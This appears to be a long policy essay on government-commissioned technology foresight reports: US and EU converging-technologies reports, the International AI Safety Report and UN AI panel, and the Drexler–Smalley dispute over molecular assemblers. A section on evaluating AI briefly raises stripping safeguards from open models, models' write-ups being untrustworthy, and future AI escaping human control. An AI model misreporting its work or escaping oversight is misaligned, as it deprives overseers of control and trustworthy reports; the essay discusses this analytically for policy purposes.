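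The group's rejection of enhancement was also only partly its own finding. In the terms of reference, printed at the back of the report, the foresight unit had asked for research on cooperation that would "break with the idea of the individual performance being the only criteria" of success. By Nordmann's count, only seven members mainly represented the natural sciences or engineering. To find out whether enhancement was worth funding, the Commission would have needed to ask a more open question and appoint more neuroscientists.

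The group had a method for deciding what to fund without knowing the future. It considered three choices facing Europe: whether public resistance to technology would matter, whether policy would protect cultural diversity, and whether growth would outrank social and environmental justice. It developed four scenarios for 2020 from the possible combinations. Health, education and communications infrastructure were research priorities with general public support in all four. Energy and the environment were also priorities, but more contested. The reasoning is sound, though the topics are so broad that almost any European government would have funded them anyway.

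### What each report led to

The American report led to more conferences and more reports. The organisers held a second convergence conference in February 2003 and another in New York in 2004. Bainbridge and Roco's *Progressive Convergence*, published in a later volume, described the four fields as already unifying rapidly. The report also had influence abroad. Coenen and colleagues state that the Commission set up its expert group largely in reaction to the American work.

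Laboratories that changed course are much harder to find. CONTECS, an EU-funded project on converging technologies and the social sciences, reviewed the debate some years later. According to its *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, the project's researchers thought that people often mistook the American effort for a major official initiative. They also found the concept "not yet very apparent" in the relevant natural sciences and engineering. Nordmann's group had cited MIT's Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies as an example of convergence research in the American style, but the institute opened in March 2002, three months before the American report appeared, so the label was applied to work that the US Army was already funding.

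The National Science Foundation returned to the word in 2016, when it made "convergence research" one of ten big ideas for future investment. In 2019 it launched the Convergence Accelerator, which funds teams from several disciplines to work on practical problems. Roco links these programmes to the 2002 report, since he stayed at the foundation and edited a sequel with Bainbridge and others in 2013. But the foundation now defines convergence as deep integration of disciplines around a specific and compelling problem, with no mention of enhancing people and no special place for the nanoscale. This is closer to the European definition, although there is no sign that the foundation borrowed it. The National Research Council had also published a report on convergence in 2014, about joining the life sciences with physics and engineering. Because the word has several possible origins, its reuse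 is poor evidence that the 2002 report shaped the later programmes.

Nordmann's group made 16 recommendations. It wanted converging technologies to become a theme of European research funding, with a coordinating office, a permanent observatory to monitor the social effects and a process for writing European design principles. The Commission presented the report at a conference in Brussels in September 2004, where its officials explained that much research that could be labelled "converging technologies" was already under way. The next EU research programme, which began in 2007, did not include converging technologies among its ten themes for collaborative research.

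Social research did better. The Commission issued a call for studies of converging technologies and the "European knowledge-based society", which led to KNOWLEDGE NBIC, a project on the social consequences of the four fields that ran from 2006 to 2009. The CONTECS researchers reported that people came to see the expert group's concept as the official EU approach, and that it inspired a range of other research. They were part of that research, so they had some interest in saying so. The expert group also had an interest, since it recommended more support for philosophy, the economics of technology and foresight methods, which were several members' own fields.

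Parliaments took an interest too. Members of the European Parliament heard the recommendations at a Brussels workshop (CORDIS, *The opportunities and challenges of converging technologies*). The Parliament then commissioned its own assessment. *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies* (Berloznik, Casert and colleagues, 2006) drew on a literature review, interviews with four experts with very different outlooks, and a workshop on 27 June 2006. It warned that talk of a technological heaven or hell was crowding out ordinary research practice, and recommended the expert group's down-to-earth attitude. The June workshop ended with questions for further study, including who was steering the technologies. In Germany, Coenen wrote a 266-page report for the parliament's technology assessment office, which he summarised in *The debate about converging technologies* (2008).

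The expert group probably wasn't responsible for the code of conduct for nanotechnology research that the Commission recommended in February 2008. The group had asked for work towards an international code of good conduct, but it took the idea from the Commission's own 2004 nanotechnology strategy, so the Commission might well have written its code without the group.

Both reports led to a large literature but to few, if any, research programmes in the laboratory sciences. It had some value, particularly in making human enhancement a topic of public debate, and American researchers later took that topic to citizens' forums. Nordmann himself came to think that ethicists were spending too much effort on speculative technologies.

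### Decisions for whoever commissions the report

Roco helped edit the American convergence report while leading the nanotechnology programme that stood to grow if its vision caught on, and some contributors worked in fields that the foundation funded. This created an obvious risk of bias. His experience in helping get nanotechnology into the budget may have been an advantage, but the report offered agencies no money. The European report's writers were more independent, but they worked for a foresight unit that did not control the main research themes. Whoever commissions a report can reduce both problems by letting the officials who hold the budget help set the questions and giving outsiders control of the answers.

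The American volume contained sober chapters, but its overview left out the doubts raised in them. The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who took part only briefly, published a newspaper account of the experience in 2005, three years too late for the report's first readers. The European group handled dissent better. Individual members wrote position papers, four subgroups wrote their own reports, and invited experts submitted comments before the conference. But most officials would still have read only the main report, so a short list in its summary of who disagreed and about what would have served them better than the separate papers.

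No official had to reply to either report. The European group asked for a formal Commission paper on converging technologies but could not require one. By contrast, the British government is expected to reply to reports from House of Commons select committees within two months. These replies are often evasive, but they put any refusal and the reasons for it on the record, so people can later judge whether the reasons were good.

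### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Two bodies now write reports of this kind on AI for the whole world. After the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a review of the science of advanced AI safety, according to the British government's page on the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it.

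The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 by resolution 79/325 and appointed its 40 members for three years from February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel must report every year to a UN meeting on AI governance, according to an April article by UN News (2026). Its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July. The panel's subject is broader than Bengio's, since it also covers the opportunities and social impacts of AI.

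| | US report, 2002 | European report, 2004 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN preliminary report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | National Science Foundation and Commerce Department | European Commission | UK government, on a mandate from the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Authors | About 80 contributors | 25 experts | More than 100 experts | 40-member panel |
| Control of the text | Two foundation staff | Chair, rapporteur and group | Chair and independent experts | The panel |
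| Policy advice | Research priorities | 16 recommendations | No specific policy recommendations | Evidence for governments to use |
| Duty on governments to reply | None | None | None | None |

Both AI reports were written more independently than the American convergence report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, but Bengio and colleagues state that the independent experts had full discretion over its content. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes their mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can soften the wording, but it makes it hard for a government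 to claim later that it didn't accept the summary. A minister can ignore either AI report without contradicting anything the government has signed.

The promoter problem remains in a milder form. Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI since 2023 and founded a non-profit that works on safer systems, but unlike Roco, he does not run a funding programme for the field. The report's secretariat sits inside AISI, which itself tests AI models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A report like this needs staff who understand the subject, but a sceptical reader could still check whether the report is as critical of model testing as it is of other safety methods.

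The January 2025 report states that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. It acknowledges disagreement more openly than the American convergence overview, though phrases such as "some experts" don't identify which experts, or how many. The UN panel could go further, since a member who serves in a personal capacity can disagree in public without embarrassing a government.

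Neither process obliges a government to do anything. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes that the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, though it favours technical practices such as using several layers of protection against the same risk. The British government's list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* commits the advisers, but not the ministers who nominated them, to promoting the findings in their own countries. A July explainer by UN News (2026) says governments "can use" the UN panel's reports when they make policy. Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted by the United Nations, urged leaders to act on the preliminary report without delay. They could discuss it at the meeting in Geneva that July. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, had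 voted against the panel's appointment.

Leaving out recommendations probably makes it easier for rival governments to support a scientific report, and they can still reply to it. Within a fixed period, a government could say which main findings it accepts, which it disputes and on what evidence, and which of its plans depend on a finding being wrong. An AI safety institute could draft the technical part, and a named minister could sign the reply. Because both AI reports are meant to appear regularly, each new edition could also open by checking the forecasts in the last one, a step the convergence editors never built into their plan.

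## Testing whether a far-reaching technical claim is feasible

Foresight reports cover whole fields and rarely settle whether any one claim is true. In 2003 Congress considered a single claim, Drexler's proposal that machines could build products by placing reactive molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. He had developed the idea in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), and the best-known chemist in the official programme said it was impossible. Congress ordered a study, but before the bill became law, lawmakers changed the study's question to one that chemists had already largely answered.

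### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), had campaigned for the NNI. In September 2001 he published his case against assemblers in the Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. According to its subheading, such robots would "never" arrive.

When molecules react, all the atoms near the reaction site affect one another, so whether the right bond forms depends on the positions of perhaps a dozen atoms. Smalley inferred from this that a machine would have to hold each of those atoms with a separate arm. He saw two problems with that. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit together in a space about a nanometre across. They would also be sticky, because the atoms at the tip of an arm would bond to the atom it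 carried, and the arm often couldn't release that atom in the right place.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a machine grips a reactive molecule by a larger handle and brings it to the workpiece at a chosen angle. The machine doesn't need to hold each atom in the molecule, because the atoms are already bonded to their neighbours. It can release the molecule if its tool is chosen to hold the molecule less firmly than the workpiece does. In one of his examples, the machine pushes a small carbon-bearing molecule into a strained double bond, twists it by 90 degrees to break one of the bonds to the tool, and pulls back to break the other.

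His best evidence was the ribosome, which builds proteins without running into either problem. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Drexler's allies Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, gives the same answer as *Nanosystems*. It points out that ordinary chemistry could supply parts of 10 to 100 atoms, and the machine would only have to put them together. Parts that size leave more room for the tools.

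The ribosome is a counterexample to Smalley's objection as he first stated it, because cells could not make proteins if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental obstacles to building by position. But the ribosome doesn't show that a machine could build diamond or steel in the same way, and Smalley turned to that point in an exchange of letters with Drexler. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 1 December 2003) contains all four letters.

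Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, and asked what liquid it would work in. He argued that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of titanium. He overstated the need for water, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes also work in organic solvents. But his main question was fair, because a machine that made hard, dry materials would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had yet demonstrated at any scale.

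Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning arms, not enzymes, to bring molecules together. Exact positioning would replace the solvent by keeping apart molecules that shouldn't react. Using the standard theory of reaction rates, he calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of workable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list".

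The dispute is about whether that list of reactions is long enough. Drexler needed only enough reactions to make useful products and the machine's own parts, and neither he nor Smalley showed whether the list contained them. Someone had to try the most promising reactions with real tools and count the failures, because more letters could not have settled the question. Drexler also hadn't specified a complete machine. *Nanosystems* contains a design for an arm of about four million atoms, but it doesn't specify where each atom goes or how anyone would build the first arm.

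Smalley ended by treating the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which is a poor argument. On his blog Soft Machines, Richard Jones, a British physicist who has criticised Drexler's designs in detail, doubted that the exchange had settled the matter (*If biology is so smart*). Drexler asked twice in the letters for an independent scientific review. Two days after the letters appeared, President Bush signed a law that ordered a review, but on a different subject.

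### How Congress changed the question

The study began as an amendment by David Wu, a Democratic congressman from Oregon. The House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the report that accompanied the bill, records that the committee adopted the amendment by voice vote on 1 May 2003. Three weeks earlier, the president of the Foresight Institute had testified at the committee's hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society. Readers can compare the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), with the law Bush signed, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

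| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| Main question | Is it technically feasible to manufacture materials and devices at the molecular scale? | Is molecular self-assembly technically feasible as a way of doing so? |
| Other topics | The state of the technology, the main barriers, and relevant research under way or planned | None |
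| Verdict | A consensus, if possible, on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible | An answer to the main question only |
| If the answer is yes | An estimated date for commercial use, and a research agenda | Nothing further |
| Deadline | Three years after the law | June 2005 |

The main sentence is almost the same in both texts, but someone inserted "molecular self-assembly for" and deleted the four tasks that followed. In self-assembly, loose parts jostle at random and stick where they fit, without a machine guiding them, as water molecules do when they form ice. Drexler expected to use self-assembly to make his first simple machines, but his proposal depended on what those machines would then do. People also already knew that self-assembly worked, and one critic compared the new study to an inquiry into whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

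The wording had changed by the end of October. On his blog Nanobot (2003), the journalist Howard Lovy quoted an official of the national coordination office as saying that the Senate draft of 30 October included studies of self-assembly and of self-replicating machines. Lovy had also heard of behind-the-scenes lobbying. Rawstern (2003), in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, collected the evidence as it came out over the following months. Nathan Tinker, of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, told Lovy that the group's leaders had complained to Senator John McCain's staff about the House study. The leaders wanted the government to focus on technologies likely to reach the market within about 15 years. The group's director, Mark Modzelewski, said that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

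Rawstern wanted the original study restored, so his selection of quotations is one-sided, but the most damaging ones come from the alliance's own leaders. They show that the alliance lobbied for the change and welcomed the result, but they don't prove that McCain's staff acted because of the lobbying, and Modzelewski mocked the idea of a plot.

The alliance's point about markets is a reasonable argument against spending heavily on assemblers, but a weak one against studying whether they are possible. A study costs very little, and a clear finding that assemblers were impossible would have helped the companies that feared being associated with them. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians who praised nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of molecular manufacturing rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers. If so, those politicians particularly needed to know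 whether molecular manufacturing was possible.

Congress also kept a separate study of whether the country needed standards or guidelines for several topics, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. So the law called for advice on handling such machines but not for an assessment of whether anyone could build them.

### The 2006 study

The National Research Council gave both studies to the committee that was reviewing the whole NNI. The council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) lists 23 members, among them physicists, engineers, an economist, lawyers and a pastor. The proponents had a proper hearing. One member, Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation, was also on the Foresight Institute's board, and the committee held a workshop on self-assembly in February 2005. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation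 toward molecular manufacturing*, the speakers included people from Foresight, Zyvex (a Texas company founded to develop assemblers) and two other groups that favoured the idea, as well as sympathetic academics.

The committee answered in a single chapter, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee first divided its assigned question into materials, such as a lump of brass, and devices with working parts, such as a door lock. It concluded that self-assembly was feasible for both, because factories already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. It then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision, which brought back much of what the Senate had removed.

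They argue that self-assembly alone would not be enough because parts that come together at random cannot correct mistakes. If each joint fails with probability *p*, a structure with *n* joints is perfect with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one joint in a thousand fails, a structure of 100 joints is perfect about 90 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 joints 37 per cent. At 10,000 joints, only about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds. Cells and factories avoid this problem by restricting how parts can move and removing faulty parts at each stage.

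The same arithmetic applies to Drexler's machines. If building his four-million-atom arm took one operation per atom, an error rate of one in a million would leave fewer than 2 per cent of the arms without a fault. He argued that positional control would bring errors far below that rate, a claim that has to be tested by measurement.

The committee accepted more of Drexler's theory than Smalley had. It wrote that his technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and it identified no law of physics that the proposed machines would break. It also cited experiments in which one group had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and another had removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put phosphorus atoms in the gaps. The committee saw no fundamental barrier to patterning silicon atom by atom. It calculated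 that industry would get there in about 40 years if the smallest features in chip factories kept halving every five years. At that rate, the features would have reached about 6 nanometres by 2025. The newest chip-making machines can print features of about 8 nanometres, so the trend has held fairly well so far.

The committee judged that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions Drexler's proposed factories could carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. The range of reactions was also the subject of Smalley's list. The committee also thought nobody could say how complex or how perfect the factories' products would be, or which line of research would lead to such factories. It compared the theory to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to recent studies of space elevators, cables that would reach into orbit. Rockets reached orbit 54 years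 after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison is consistent with either success or failure.

The committee's recommendations were sensible but vague. It wanted scientists from the separate fields to identify directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, choose a few basic experiments on which the long-term goal depended, and outline small demonstrations that would be useful in their own right. It also recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental results and connect them to the theory. But it didn't name a reaction to try, an agency to fund it, an amount or a date, so any agency could agree with the chapter and do nothing.

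Both sides could also cite the committee's report as support. Drexler later said the committee had found his analysis sound, considered theory insufficient and thought research in this direction deserved support. That is close to what the committee wrote in the chapter, though warmer in tone. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute called the report "quite good compared to previous reports" and hoped NNI money would follow.

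The committee did not answer the other question, about guidelines for self-replicating machines. It decided that assessing the more futuristic topics would be "premature and speculative at best", and wrote about real rather than perceived risks. This may have been a fair judgement about guidelines, but it meant that after two studies ordered by Congress, no official body had examined whether a self-replicating machine was possible.

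### What governments funded afterwards

In the United States, very little money followed the study. Adam Keiper, the editor of The New Atlantis, wrote around the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's talk that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments the committee had called for. He was nearly right, but in 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had backed a group led by Zyvex that wanted to build structures on silicon with atomic precision. The Energy Department's work on atomically precise manufacturing came about a decade after the study.

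Britain acted sooner and spent less. In January 2007 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council brought scientists from several fields together for a week to devise projects on the "software control of matter". The aim was a machine that would build a material or device, molecule by molecule, from instructions in a computer. Jones, who directed the week, reported in Soft Machines' *New projects for the Software Control of Matter* that the council had set aside £1.5 million. The council eventually awarded £2.5 million to three projects, according to a Chemistry World article quoted in the Foresight Institute's *UK takes lead in the nanotechnology that matters*. That was about $5 million at 2007 exchange rates, less than 0.5 per cent of the NNI's annual spending.

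The first project came closest to Drexler's idea. The proposal, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *U.K. nanotechnology project causing U.S. nanoenvy*, was to use computer-controlled actuators to move molecules and other tiny parts along fixed paths, with a precision finer than a nanometre. The grant record from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, gives the long-term goal as an autonomous, non-biological nanomachine that could harvest energy and produce light or movement. A 2012 paper listed in the record is about moving single quantum dots, which was progress in handling small objects but still a long way from building a machine.

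The second project worked in water and borrowed from biology. As the University of Southampton describes it, a user would choose a sequence of chemical building blocks, software would translate the sequence into DNA, and a molecular machine would read the DNA and join the blocks in that order. The team hoped to make a catalyst and a molecular wire. In 2016 some of its members published a working version that used DNA machinery to join building blocks into short chains in a programmed order. They called it a molecular assembler. It resembles a very simple ribosome and can't make diamond or silicon.

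The third project, the Matter Compiler, was mainly computer modelling of how engineers might control such assembly.

The best test of the dry version was work funded by a separate grant. In 2008 the research council gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about £1.5 million over five years to try diamond-building reactions that Freitas and Merkle had simulated. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth using only mechanical force from a microscope tip, but did not build anything out of diamond.

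### Was money the obstacle?

Keiper argues that nobody can know whether the proposal would work because nobody paid to find out. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* disagrees, arguing that if Moriarty could get a grant, others could have too, and that supporters should produce results before they ask for a large programme. It also notes that Singularity University, a school for futurists, had found backers. This comparison is weak because people who will pay for a course on the future won't necessarily pay for a vacuum microscope. Moriarty's grant is better evidence, but he applied to a British council that had just invited such work, and American researchers had no equivalent.

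Jones's reply to Keiper contains stronger evidence. He estimated that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research. The quarrel between Drexler and the chemists meant little in China, Japan or South Korea, yet nobody there had built an assembler either. He added that chemistry with microscope tips had proved harder and less useful than expected. He also doubted the dry designs on physical grounds. In water, the surrounding molecules constantly knock nanoscale parts about, and the parts tend to stick together, so biological machines work on quite different principles from gears and conveyor belts. Drexler would answer that his factories keep water out, but that leaves the problem of building the first one.

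Other countries may have copied the American definition of nanotechnology along with its priorities, so their failure to build an assembler is not fully independent evidence. Still, technical difficulty is a likelier reason than a Senate amendment that nobody in the world has built one. Lack of money better explains why people still know so little about how far the chemistry could go. A few groups tried a few reactions on grants that ended after several years. A programme of perhaps $10 million a year could have tested dozens of reactions by 2015 and reported which ones failed.

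Progress since then has come mostly from outside Drexler's dry designs. In 2022 Zyvex's successor began selling a machine that removes hydrogen atoms from silicon in patterns less than a nanometre wide, a commercial form of the technique the 2006 committee described. Australian researchers use the same approach to build experimental quantum processors from single phosphorus atoms, and by 2025 had one with 11 quantum bits. Protein design, which Drexler named as the first step in 1981, has advanced furthest. In 2024 David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins and predicting their shapes by computer. A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, still works on placing molecules mechanically along the lines Freitas and Merkle proposed. None of these groups has a general-purpose assembler, and Smalley's list has grown since 2003 but is still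 short.

### A procedure for judging feasibility

An official who receives a claim of this kind could avoid most of these problems by taking five steps in order.

1. State the claim in words that both its supporters and its critics accept. Smalley spent two years attacking fingers that Drexler said he had never proposed, and Congress then ordered a study of a different process. Before anyone begins work, the proponent should confirm in writing that the question describes the proposal.
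2. Name the observation that would change each side's mind. For assemblers, it might have been a tool that added carbon to chosen sites on a diamond surface 100 times in a row with no more than one error. Supporters would also have had to say what would count against them, such as three well-equipped laboratories failing at the ten reactions that simulations rated easiest.
3. Choose a panel that could judge that observation. A committee of 23 with a whole national programme to review had little time for one chapter. Six or seven people would do, most of them experimenters in the relevant chemistry, with one member chosen by each side. People whose budgets depend on the answer can give evidence but should not vote.
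4. Pay for the test when ordering the study. The 2006 committee could say what kind of experiment was missing but had no money to commission one, and the agencies that did have money were not obliged to read the chapter. A small reserved fund, open to sceptics as well as supporters, would have given the recommendation some effect.
5. Fix a date to look again. The committee wrote twice that important matters could not be reliably predicted "at this time", but Congress had ordered a "one-time study". A second panel in 2011 could have checked the British results and either raised the funding or ended it.

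The second step is the hardest, because a proponent can always say that the experiment used the wrong tool or came too early. Agreeing on the test in advance helps, as does treating repeated excuses as evidence against the claim. The procedure can only show whether the claim is becoming more or less plausible, not prove it impossible, but that is usually enough to decide next year's budget.

### Measuring what AI can do

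People who test claims about AI have a large advantage over the 2006 committee because the systems exist and anyone with access can run them. They can quantify some claims, though others remain hard to test.

AISI has tracked how far open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones, which companies run on their own computers. This matters because anyone with a copy of an open model can strip out its safeguards. Analysts measure the gap by counting the months between the first closed model to reach a given test score and the first open model to match it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the gap at about four to eight months. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, officials may therefore have less than a year before the same ability is freely available. But the estimate depends on the tests used. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test,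 so open models may lag further behind on unpublished tasks.

The claim that AI is already speeding up its own development is harder to test. An evaluator with access to a company's records could compare how fast its models improved at well-specified tasks before and after its researchers came to rely on AI. Any large speed-up would be fairly easy to see.

Attributing progress to AI would be harder, because that means estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help, while the company was also changing in other ways. Much of research is also deciding which problem to work on, which well-specified tasks don't test. If the company kept its most informative records secret, readers would have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, much as Congress had to rely on the National Research Council's.

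A test of whether AI can do research by itself could follow the second step of the procedure more closely. The evaluator would pick a training method that people had recently invented and the model had not seen, ask the model to invent one as good, and give it computing power for experiments. A model whose method achieved half the improvement of the human one would score 50 per cent. The evaluator would need to measure the result directly instead of trusting the model's write-up.

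Such a test could support the claim or count against it, and the score would be easy to understand. But it would cover only one method and would soon become outdated, because newer models might learn about the human method in training. A panel would need a new, unpublished discovery each time it repeated the test.

A company's models could score badly on this test and still speed up its research a great deal, by writing code and running experiments quickly while people supply the main ideas. An official who wants to know whether AI research could soon run without people should therefore ask for both the test score and the speed-up, measured every few months, and decide beforehand what score would require action.

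The claim that future AI systems will escape human control is harder to test, because those systems don't exist yet. When AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, told the prime minister that they were highly uncertain about it, they were in roughly the same position as the 2006 committee. Unlike the committee, they run a laboratory and can test each new generation of models. Before the next generation arrives, AISI could publish two short lists, one of results that would make its directors more worried and one of results that would make them less worried, and set a date for reporting which ones it had seen.

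## Responding to claims of catastrophe

Testing a technical claim fairly takes years, but officials facing a frightened public have to answer sooner. When people began asking about grey goo, some officials argued that it was infeasible, some referred the claim to a study, and others turned to a more immediate hazard, the toxicity of nanoparticles. Any of these responses can be right, but officials can also use any of them to avoid the question.

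### How grey goo became a public fear

Drexler's 1986 warning was more careful than its reputation suggests. In a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he described artificial "plants" that could crowd out real ones with "an inedible foliage", and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. He wrote that such machines could be impossible to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". Much of the chapter containing this passage, and of the next, dealt with preparation and with governments that might use molecular machines as weapons or to control their own people. Grey goo took up two paragraphs and a note, but *Omni* magazine brought it to a mass readership in November 1986.

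In April 2000, three months after Clinton announced the NNI, the fear gained a more prominent advocate in Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. His *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" covered nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics together. He thought they were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. A machine or organism could copy itself many times, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A small group might also misuse these technologies without the rare materials and large plants that a bomb requires. Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning that scientists would give up research that was too dangerous, much as the United States had given up biological weapons.

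Also in 2000, Robert Freitas, Drexler's ally, published the first serious calculation of how fast self-copying machines could consume living matter without anyone noticing. No government had asked for it. The machines would release heat as they broke down plants and built copies. If they spread slowly enough to warm the planet by no more than about 4°C, they would need roughly 20 months to finish. Faster machines would release heat more quickly, so people would detect them sooner. Freitas concluded that prepared defenders could catch every version he examined, but he still called for a moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware.

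Freitas assumed that the machines could exist, so his result doesn't show whether they can. But it replaced a vague fear with a rate, a temperature and something to monitor. A physicist could have checked the figures for an official in a week or two.

### Rebutting the claim

The National Science Foundation held a workshop on the social implications of nanotechnology in September 2000, and many participants had Joy's essay in mind. In a short piece for the workshop, Smalley wrote that the "nanobots" people feared were a fantasy and that the national programme should go ahead. He set out this position more fully a year later with his argument about "fat" and "sticky" fingers.

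John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid gave Joy a different answer. They argued that he had described technology advancing while society stayed the same, when in practice people regulate, resist and adapt to new technologies as they arrive. This is a good reply to most forecasts of technological doom, which tend to leave out how society would respond. It works less well for an accident that would be over in days or months, because society would have to adapt before it happened.

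In Britain the fear became associated with Prince Charles, who had called on the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to look into the risks of nanotechnology. In June 2003 ministers commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Before it was published on 29 July 2004, the prince wrote that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and that such ideas belonged in science fiction. The study covered self-replicating machines in a short annex. The two academies had found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could make one, and little interest in trying. They judged the possibility too remote to concern regulators and focused mostly on nanoparticles.

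A rebuttal takes little time or money, and if the critics publish their reasons, other experts can check them. Chemists can often rule out a proposed mechanism in an afternoon, and an official who commissions a two-year inquiry into every frightening idea will have no time for anything else. A rebuttal fails if it addresses a claim nobody is making, or if critics keep repeating it after the proponents have changed their design. Smalley's rebuttal failed because Drexler had never proposed the fingers it argued against. The British annex was better because it claimed only that evidence was lacking. But it didn't say what discovery should make a regulator look again, so readers could easily take "not for now" to mean "never".

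### Referring it to a study

The US House Committee on Science held a hearing on 9 April 2003, recorded in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The staff's briefing paper cited Joy's essay and *Prey*, a 2002 novel by Michael Crichton about a swarm of intelligent nanorobots. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman, called grey goo "the most extravagant fear" about nanotechnology and said he did not share it, but gave no reason. He worried instead that the debate itself might turn into grey goo.

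The committee sent its four witnesses questions in advance. None was about whether a self-copying machine was possible, although two of the witnesses had strong views on this.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil told the committee in writing that experts now agreed assemblers were feasible, though Smalley's article had made plain that they did not. He mainly argued against relinquishment, saying that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts and that a ban would push it underground, where it would be more dangerous. He drew some reassurance from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defenders had kept them to a nuisance. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because people can restore a computer from a backup but not a forest. Kurzweil argued that deadlier threats would provoke a stronger response,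 but that only helps if the response comes in time. His claim that engineered pathogens were the more immediate danger was more persuasive.

The other, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, asked Congress for a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would put their cases to unbiased physicists. Her proposal became the feasibility study that the Senate later rewrote.

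The political theorist Langdon Winner, the third witness, asked whether it was wise to experiment with technologies with irreversible effects. He also warned the committee against creating a profession of "nanoethicists", because in his experience bioethicists rarely said no. He preferred panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries.

Congress put something from each of them into the Act of December 2003. As U.S. Congress worded it, the programme had to consider social concerns that included the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Citizens' panels were among the suggested ways of consulting the public. The Act's separate study of guidelines for responsible development covered six topics, which the National Research Council reproduced in its statement of task:

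- self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices
- the release of such machines into nature
- encryption
- defensive technologies
- the enhancement of human intelligence
- the development of artificial intelligence

In 2006 the council's committee answered the general question but did not give any of the six listed topics the assessment that Congress had requested. It recommended more research on how nanomaterials affect health and the environment, and more attention to ethical and social issues. Calling self-replicating machines a premature topic was defensible, but the same was less true of encryption and defensive technologies, which armies and banks already had reason to care about.

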